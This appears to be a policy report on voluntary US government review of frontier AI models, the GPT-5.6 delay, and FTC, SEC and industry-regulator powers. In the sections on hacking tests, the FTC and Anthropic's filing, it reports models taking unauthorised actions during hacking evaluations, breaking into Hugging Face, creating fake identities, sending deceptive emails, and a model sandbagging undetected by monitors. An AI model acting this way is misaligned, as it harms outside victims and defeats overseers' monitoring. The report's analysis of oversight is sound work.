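No federal law requires a company to show the government a model before releasing it. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review for models that are exceptionally good at hacking, and one of its clauses rules out compulsory licensing. Yet within four weeks of the order, the government had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had held back a launch at the White House's request. How voluntary the review is in practice depends on what happens to companies that refuse it.

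### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps to protect civilian networks, 60 days to set up the review. According to the text in the Federal Register, it works roughly as follows:

1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and set a threshold.
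2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model passes the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners".
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together choose organisations that will get the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

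The order's 30-day period comes before the model goes to the trusted partners, as Just Security points out, although people often describe it as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access, and no criteria for choosing them. A powerful model could therefore stay within a small group of companies for months if its developer and the government agreed.

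Section 3 also sets no standard that a model must meet before release. Designation leads only to an offer of access, and nothing in the section lets an official refuse a release. Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. However, that clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws.

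An earlier draft of the order, also voluntary, would have given the government access for 90 days instead of 30. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, two scholars at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared a leaked copy of the draft with the final text and found that this was the main difference. Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, with technology executives at the ceremony, but he withdrew it at the last minute after he, his advisers and some of the executives had raised concerns.

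That spring, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, had suggested a much stricter approach, in which the government would vet new models "just like an FDA drug", as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the clause against licensing was also new in the June version, so the administration seems to have wanted to end that discussion.

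### The launch of GPT-5.6

The review had its first real trial in late June, more than a month before the agencies' deadline to finish the framework. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI executives told reporters at the time that no voluntary framework existed yet.

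On 26 June, OpenAI began what it called a limited preview of three versions of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna. About 20 organisations got access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI said that it had acted at the government's request and had shared the participants' names with officials. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), relaying a report in The Information, says that Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case. If so, OpenAI gave officials the final decision on who got access, which it would have kept by only sharing names.

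Altman publicly called the limited launch "bad news". In a statement carried by WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, OpenAI said it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". TechSpot reports that the administration wanted to let intelligence agencies find threats before hostile governments and criminals could get the model.

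On 8 July the White House cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch after technical testing and talks with OpenAI executives, according to an Axios report cited in Holmberg (2026), *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*. OpenAI released it to the public the next day. The delay was only 13 days, but OpenAI had waited for permission that no law required. It is unclear what the White House would have done if the tests had gone badly, or if OpenAI had launched anyway.

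### A framework that only companies have seen

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through it with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order classified the hacking tests and the threshold but not the framework, which many people outside the industry had expected to read. The official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something "to everyone" just because it was unclassified.

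Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for its most important technology (Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked among other things whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

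Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefing or spoke to those who did. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit a version as close to launch as possible, and officials from several agencies would review it. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's employees would have limited use of it.

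Testing a nearly finished model lets officials examine the same safeguards that customers will encounter. But by then the developer has finished most of the training and may have been using the model internally for weeks. If the testers find a serious problem, the company also has a launch date and a marketing campaign at stake.

The apparent omission of open-weight models is odd on security grounds, since nobody can undo their release. One reason may be that Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other Chinese laboratories that publish strong open models would be very unlikely to send them to the NSA first. American developers of open models are divided about whether the omission helps them. They avoid a possible delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

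### How companies released later models

According to Forlini, Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a security model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. Less public information is available about the period after the framework was complete.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for hacking. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to do more safety testing. A limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, which included the US government, according to the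 blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at launch, describes the company's own tests but does not mention a government review or clearance.

Anthropic did something similar on 9 November, when it released Fable 5.2 to everyone and let organisations doing security or biomedical work apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users in late October, and it released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was in use by mid-November, when the research group Epoch AI published an evaluation of it.

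There appears to be no public account of a government review of Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. Officials probably saw Fable 5.2 before its launch, because Anthropic had promised early access when Commerce lifted the June export controls. For the other two models, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies followed the framework and the review went smoothly, or whether no review took place.

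Frequent releases also make a thorough review difficult. Artificial Analysis counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. If the government had tested each of the four for the full 30 days, it would have been testing several Google models at once, along with other developers' models.

### Who does the testing

The NSA, which breaks into foreign networks and protects American military ones, probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake. The paper suggests bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also calls for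 published criteria for trusted partners. The centres it names would be independent of the AI companies but less independent of the NSA, because they rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

The government's civilian testers work at a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

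OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI did so later. The agreements cover testing both before and after release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. The CSIS scholars therefore saw the June order as largely extending existing practice to a wider range of agencies. But section 3 gives the centre no role of its own, and requires the agencies only to consult Commerce, through the head of NIST.

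ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

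Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worry that officials in that office could tone down or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but without published results nobody outside could check whether the critics were right. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps partly in the hope that more staff would finish the tests sooner.

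### Is this licensing without a law?

The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing system". It argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single step does, because the administration has decided what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after export controls had taken its main rival's newest models off the market. The centre infers that this influenced OpenAI's decision. That is very likely, though OpenAI also had other reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

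Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis and the October questions about the framework, worries most about favouritism. He suggests that officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could delay one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner offers these as hypotheticals. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the public would have little chance of finding out if it did.

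Criticism has also come from the right. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Nolan that the administration seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. Kristian Stout, director of innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), was more favourable. On the day Trump signed the order, Stout praised it in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) for treating AI as a security issue "without pretending every model should need a federal permission slip". But he warned that a process built on classified tests and federal decisions could "grow teeth later". Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic ten days after the signing.

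The arrangement also keeps disputes out of court. Under an ordinary licensing law, a company that is denied a license can challenge the decision as a violation of the statute. A company that agrees to a government request has no such decision to challenge and no licensing statute to cite. Federal courts generally review only an agency's final actions, and a request usually isn't one. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

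A company could still argue that the request was really a threat. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of "objectionable" books and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, and the state said that distributors were free to ignore it. The Supreme Court held that this informal censorship violated the First Amendment. With GPT-5.6, however, the White House appears to have objected to what the model could do to computer systems, not to any opinion it expressed, so a court might not treat the delay as a restraint on speech. The company would also have to sue officials whose goodwill it wanted for its next launch.

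The Just Security essay about Trump's order and the "chokepoint state" questions whether the leading companies are victims. They helped design the framework, they help choose the trusted partners, and they gain official approval that smaller rivals will struggle to get. On this view, the companies and the White House are dividing control of the market between them. OpenAI's complaints about GPT-5.6 do not quite fit this view, but a company can dislike one delay and still prefer a system it helped shape. Stout fears the same bottleneck and thinks only the best-funded companies could get through it.

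The administration's best argument is speed. A formal rule usually takes a year or more, and Biden's reporting rule never took effect. In June, officials faced a new model within weeks of learning how well such systems could hack. They asked for a short delay, ran tests and let the launch proceed. If such a review catches even one serious flaw, a 13-day delay will seem worthwhile. But while the need for speed can justify acting before the rules are ready, it cannot justify keeping them secret once officials have finished them.

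Just Security's essay on the "right map" differs from both the critics and the defenders in arguing that the government has picked the one danger it can measure well. Testers can check whether a software flaw exists and whether the model exploits it, but experts disagree about how to test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. The essay therefore concludes that the order supplies what a compulsory system would need, and that the order's main fault is that it is voluntary. A reckless developer could decline to take part, as could a cooperative one that changed its mind.

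The argument for legal force is persuasive, but the case for the test is a little overstated. Stout thinks models gradually get better at finding flaws, in which case any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary. More importantly, a hacking score measures what a model can do without its safeguards, but the dispute over Fable 5 was about whether the safeguards would hold, which is a much less clear-cut question.

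Congress would have to pass a law to make government testing before release mandatory. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI, "where it can be seen and questioned". No such law exists yet, but "licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI waited for clearance. There is no public evidence that the term describes any launch since the framework was finished.

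### What a company risks by refusing

The order contains no penalty. A developer can decline to submit a model and release it the next day without breaking any law.

A company that refuses testing faces other risks. Commerce could send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, and the head of Commerce's export bureau has more or less told companies to keep that in mind. Agencies could stop buying from the company, or the Pentagon could look for grounds to label it a supply-chain risk. The company would also lose its say over which partners get early access, and it might miss a useful warning about flaws its own testers had overlooked.

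These risks vary widely between companies. An export control would badly hurt a company with hundreds of millions of foreign users, as a designation would a defence supplier. A start-up that sells only to American businesses could refuse testing at less risk, as could a laboratory that keeps its best model for internal use. The pressure is therefore strongest on large, visible companies, which were already the most likely to cooperate.

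Punishing a refusal would also create legal risks for the government. If Commerce imposed a licence requirement the day after a company turned down the review, the company could cite section 3(c) as evidence that officials were using export law to compel something the president had called voluntary. The company might not win, because judges have little power to review export decisions, but officials would find the requirement embarrassing to explain.

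Trump himself has sounded doubtful about inspecting models at all. After his lunch with technology executives on 29 September, he told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to "get into these models" because they were so complex. He talked instead about catching people who misuse them: "we are going to nab them" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

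### What a test of hacking ability leaves out

A model can be dangerous without being good at hacking. In October the data company Scale AI and CAISSI produced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially harmful. The government chose chemistry, so officials evidently take the danger seriously. But the NSA's threshold measures hacking, so a model could do alarmingly well on DualChem and still fall below it.

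Loss of control is even harder to test for. The NSA's tests are relevant because hacking skill would help a model escape its developer's control, but they do not show whether the model is inclined to try. OpenAI's findings on GPT-6 Astra illustrate the difference between ability and inclination. The company rates Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol and more respectful of security boundaries, but also found it harder to monitor. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

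This ability, which researchers call sandbagging, could undermine the hacking benchmark, because a model that hid its skill would score below the threshold and never become a covered frontier model. OpenAI stresses that it saw the behaviour mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Still, a secret government test lasting a few weeks is not obviously better than a developer's own monitoring.

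The order's review also comes too late for some of the worst risks. It takes place shortly before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, and one of the models involved was unreleased. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now requires a model of this class to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely, and monitors all its tool use so that people can stop it. OpenAI adopted these rules voluntarily, and section 3 does not require any company to follow them.

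Government testing can go wrong in the same way. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during hacking evaluations run by Britain's AI Security Institute in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards. It has a much larger budget than CAISSI, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models turned from the test to real targets.

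## What can federal consumer, securities and industry regulators do?

On 14 October 2026, a month after Trump's post, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents about their safety incidents. A developer can lawfully refuse to show the government a model before release, but the FTC can ask a court to enforce these demands. The FTC's main statute applies to most American businesses, so the commission comes closer than any other agency to being a general regulator of AI companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the sale of shares to the public, and the agencies that supervise particular industries have narrower powers.

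### How section 5 works

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the usual test for deception is whether a material representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" means likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone.

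In 1994, Congress defined an unfair practice as one that causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. This test does not require intent either, which gives the FTC an advantage over prosecutors in a case like the Hugging Face intrusion. Zweifel-Keegan draws the same contrast between consumer protection law and the hacking statutes in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*.

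If the FTC proves a violation before its own administrative judge, it can order the company to stop. It can also ask a federal court for an injunction. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the commission's power to seek injunctions does not let it recover consumers' money. A company that breaks an FTC order, however, can owe more than $50,000 per violation, and each day can count as a separate violation. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had broken a 2012 order on privacy.

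The FTC can also seek money from a company that breaks one of its specific rules, such as its telemarketing rules. But the FTC has no rule on the safety of AI models, and Congress has made new consumer protection rules slow to write.

Most companies settle, sometimes on demanding terms. FTC orders usually last 20 years, and those on data security often require an outside assessor to check the company's practices every two years. Under a similar order, a frontier developer would face checks somewhat like those of Amodei's embedded evaluators, and they would continue for much longer than the monitorships that prosecutors use. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' photos, after the FTC accused it of misleading those users. The FTC objected to how Everalbum had used the photos and did not claim that the models were dangerous.

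A company that challenges an FTC order in court may get it overturned. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to run a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not say what the laboratory had to do. An order to make frontier models reasonably safe would have the same weakness.

The FTC's power to gather information may be more useful than its power to punish. A civil investigative demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony from anyone who may know about a possible violation. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the agency can also order companies to file special reports even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children. It could probably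 ask frontier AI developers how they contain their agents during tests, which would give the government some of the information Biden sought under the Defense Production Act.

### Broken promises and no promises

If a developer advertised to customers that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but never hired one, that would be a fairly ordinary deception case for the FTC. The agency has brought cases for more than 20 years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and in 2020 it accused Zoom of falsely telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption.

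Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC can also enforce the accord that the leading developers signed at the White House in September, officially called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball. If so, the accord may be more than "morally binding". But it would be easier to prove that a company lacks the external auditor it promised than to prove that it lacks "robust internal controls", which almost any company can claim to have.

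The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Someone who pays for help with spreadsheets might have subscribed even if they had known that the developer had skipped an audit. Business customers probably care more, and the FTC can protect them too. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasising its attention to safety, which would make it harder for the company to argue that its safety claims were immaterial.

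NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan* (2026) notes that Anthropic has overhauled its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models, and that OpenAI has dissolved its alignment team. Section 5 does not generally stop a company from adopting a weaker policy if it announces the change before acting on it, so the law gives a cautious developer some reason to promise less.

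A developer that made no promises is unlikely to fail the deception test. The FTC might argue that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe to use, but that implied claim does not cover an experiment inside the laboratory. To challenge such an experiment, the FTC would have to argue unfairness instead.

In the Hugging Face case, the FTC could easily show that the victim could not have avoided the harm, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test. Showing substantial injury to consumers would be harder. The FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers, but Hugging Face may be too large to clearly count as one, and the agents mostly took code and internal data. OpenAI could also argue that testing models for hacking ability benefits the public.

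At an event on 25 September, the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said companies could not blame their agents. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. That argument works against a company that blames its software for following instructions, but nobody had told the July agents to do what they did. The FTC could still bring a case, because the unfairness test concerns the harm a company's practices cause, whatever the company told its agents to do.

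The words "likely to cause" seem to let the commission act before any harm occurs. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court accepted that careless computer security could be unfair, but hackers had already broken into the hotel company's systems three times. When another appeals court suspended the LabMD order in 2016, it doubted that "likely" could cover an improbable injury. This is a serious problem for using section 5 against loss of control, because a developer that runs a 5% risk of catastrophe is behaving appallingly without making catastrophe "likely" in the ordinary sense.

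### What the FTC has done about AI

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review investigations begun under Biden and to seek changes to past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach" since then, in which the commission has pulled back from cases about what AI tools can do but still pursues companies that lie about them.

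The FTC's main reversal concerned Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. Under Biden, the agency had objected that the reviews could include details unrelated to what the user had typed, according to Mondaq. A settlement in December 2024 banned Rytr from offering any service for writing reviews. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented, arguing that an AI tool should not be illegal just because someone might use it for fraud.

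In December 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC set the order aside. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* calls this the first FTC action to rely expressly on Trump's AI executive order and action plan. The commission said the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know its customers would break the law.

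If the FTC blamed a frontier developer for a customer's cyberattack, the developer would cite that decision. The decision would help less if the developer had ignored warnings about the customer, and hardly at all if the developer's own agents had carried out the attack.

The cases that the commission kept bringing are about sales claims:

| Company | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
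| Workado | It overstated how well its tool could detect AI-written text | Order against unsupported claims |
| FBA Machine | It promised large incomes from online shops run with AI software | Proposed $15.7 million judgment, partly suspended, and a ban on selling business opportunities |
| Air AI | It misled small businesses about earnings and refunds | Proposed $18 million judgment and a similar ban |
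| A media company and two partners | They sold "Active Listening" advertising that did not in fact listen to anyone | Proposed payments of $880,000 and two of $25,000 |

DiResta describes all four. The commission also resolved a case against Growth Cave in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026). None of these companies develops frontier models, and "Active Listening" apparently used no voice data. These cases show that the FTC can stop people from selling AI capabilities that don't exist, which is useful but much narrower than supervising OpenAI.

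In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broader policy on AI. Under the proposal, a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers its model toward undisclosed aims that conflict with what users reasonably expect, such as accuracy. An unintended error by the model would not be enough, but a company could break the law by misrepresenting how often its model makes errors. The FTC said its main concern was "ideological" distortion, and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state forcing companies to alter their models' answers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to a 1978 plan to limit television advertising of sugary food to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

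The policy concerns aims that a company chooses, but a misaligned model may pursue aims that its developer neither chose nor knows about. The FTC could still use much the same reasoning if a developer discovered that its model was hiding its objectives and kept advertising it as trustworthy.

The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is much more relevant to frontier AI. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the commission had opened it earlier in the year, and CBS News dates it to the summer. It was therefore probably under way, but not public, when Trump wrote his post. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that the news came out one day after the companies signed the White House accord.

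Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. Curi reports that the FTC also plans to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. The FTC can probably demand documents from METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, but would have difficulty bringing a case against it because section 5 generally covers only organisations that operate for profit.

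By mid-October the FTC was still collecting evidence and had not publicly accused either company of a violation. The demands show that Trump's government can make AI companies answer questions, but whether it can win a case using the answers is much less certain.

Ferguson also co-chairs Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Curi reports that in October the task force announced an "industry-wide mandate" that companies report incidents immediately and fix them, after what it called a "fraudulent" use of government systems by Anthropic. The FTC would have to write a rule or obtain orders against particular companies to make the mandate binding.

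### How far the president controls the commission

For 90 years the FTC had some legal independence from the White House. Congress let presidents remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of those faults. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities.

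On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues on behalf of the United States, and that the agency "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

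A president can now fire an FTC commissioner for refusing to open or close an investigation. Two days after the ruling, the FTC, which is designed to have five members, voted 2–0 to publish its AI policy. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks similar protections against removal at dozens of other agencies are now on "precarious legal footing". The SEC is very likely in the same position.

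This makes Trump's idea of a strong president as the main control on AI more realistic than it was a year earlier. But the ruling did not change what section 5 forbids. The commission must still prove its case, and a judge can reject it. A president could also order an investigation of one developer while protecting another, and only Congress or the courts could then do much about it. Congress could take back some of the FTC's powers, but Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that doing so might require enough votes to override a veto.

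### What Anthropic had to tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the SEC on Form S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft and could go public once the SEC finished its review. It published the filing on 26 October.

SEC rules require an S-1 to describe the material factors that make the shares a risky investment. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court said that courts should judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against the size of its effect. A company may therefore have to disclose even a small chance of a disaster that would ruin it.

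Ortutay reports that Anthropic spent 93 of 335 pages on risk factors, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, had used 38 of more than 250. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a drier but arguably more informative passage. Anthropic said that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including on safety, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, which could make it harder for the company to measure their alignment. Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

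A company can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company on that basis, over a privacy flaw the company had found but not disclosed. Anthropic seems to have learned from this. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), it disclosed that four models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. In one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

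Before Anthropic filed its S-1, the website The State of AI argued that securities law was unprepared for a company like Anthropic, because it was written as if the worst outcome were losing money. The website expected Anthropic to describe catastrophe as a business risk. Anthropic partly did so, warning for example that an accident with any company's frontier model could bring a public backlash and heavy regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. But it also stated the danger to humanity directly and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Leaving this out would have been hard to defend after Evan Hubinger's public warning about extinction.

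### What the SEC cannot do about the danger

SEC staff can question a draft S-1 and hold up the offering until they get satisfactory answers. If a filing is misleading, the commission can block the offering, and it can later sue the company and seek to bar its executives from running public companies. Investors can also sue. But the SEC could not reject an offering because the business is too dangerous, even if Anthropic truthfully disclosed a one in four chance that its next model would kill everyone.

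Disclosing risks candidly also protects the company, because investors who bought shares after reading a clear warning will struggle to show that anyone misled them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and wants a second prospectus for the public. The complaint is fair, but it is about the law, which requires companies to inform potential investors but not others whom their products might harm.

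Disclosure could still improve safety somewhat, because customers, journalists and members of Congress also read these filings, and a listed company must keep updating them. But Mills points out that shareholders may press Anthropic to build better models faster than it can make them safe.

The SEC's rule on cyberattacks probably would not cover an incident like July's. Since 2023, the rule has generally required public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. It covers threats to a company's own systems and information, so it would not obviously apply to a developer whose agent broke into someone else's.

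A developer that never lists its shares doesn't have to file an S-1, but the law against securities fraud still covers its private share sales. Private companies are also subject to an SEC rule against obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations. In 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements under that rule. An engineer who knows that executives lied to investors about safeguards can take the evidence to the SEC, but one who thinks a training run is reckless and has seen no such lie would probably need to report it to someone else.

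### Industry regulators and general models

Agencies that oversee particular industries have stronger safety powers than the FTC or the SEC. They can apply those powers to an AI system only when someone uses it for a purpose they regulate.

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A company usually needs the agency's permission before it sells an AI system for spotting strokes on brain scans. Because the law depends on the product's intended use, a developer usually does not need permission to sell a general assistant, even if the assistant can read the same scans.

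The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a manufacturer to recall vehicles with safety defects, including defects in software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to change Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Since 2021 the agency has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. If a carmaker built Claude into its vehicles, the agency could regulate the vehicles but would have no authority over how Anthropic trained the next Claude.

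The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, and entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. A bank that uses an AI model to assess borrowers still has to give those reasons, so it cannot rely on a model whose decisions it can't explain. These duties fall on the lender and don't extend to an AI developer that makes no loans.

These laws affect developers indirectly, since hospitals, carmakers and banks want models they can use lawfully. But a developer training a general model may not know what its customers will use it for, and the model can cause harm before it has any customers.

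### The White House's case against a new regulator

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a national framework for AI legislation. It has no legal force because it consists of recommendations to Congress (Urwin 2026, *Trump's AI Framework Prioritizes Innovation Over Regulation*). Much of it proposes new federal law on subjects such as child safety and fraud, but it recommends against creating "any new federal rulemaking body" to regulate AI. Existing agencies would supervise AI in their own industries, and companies would lead the writing of technical standards.

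The main arguments for this approach are knowledge and speed. An agency that has supervised medical devices for decades knows what can go wrong in a hospital, which a new AI agency would have to learn. Under the framework, companies could test products under relaxed rules, in "sandboxes", so that regulators could learn about the technology before writing detailed requirements. Industry standards can also change faster than formal regulations, which may be out of date by the time an agency finishes them.

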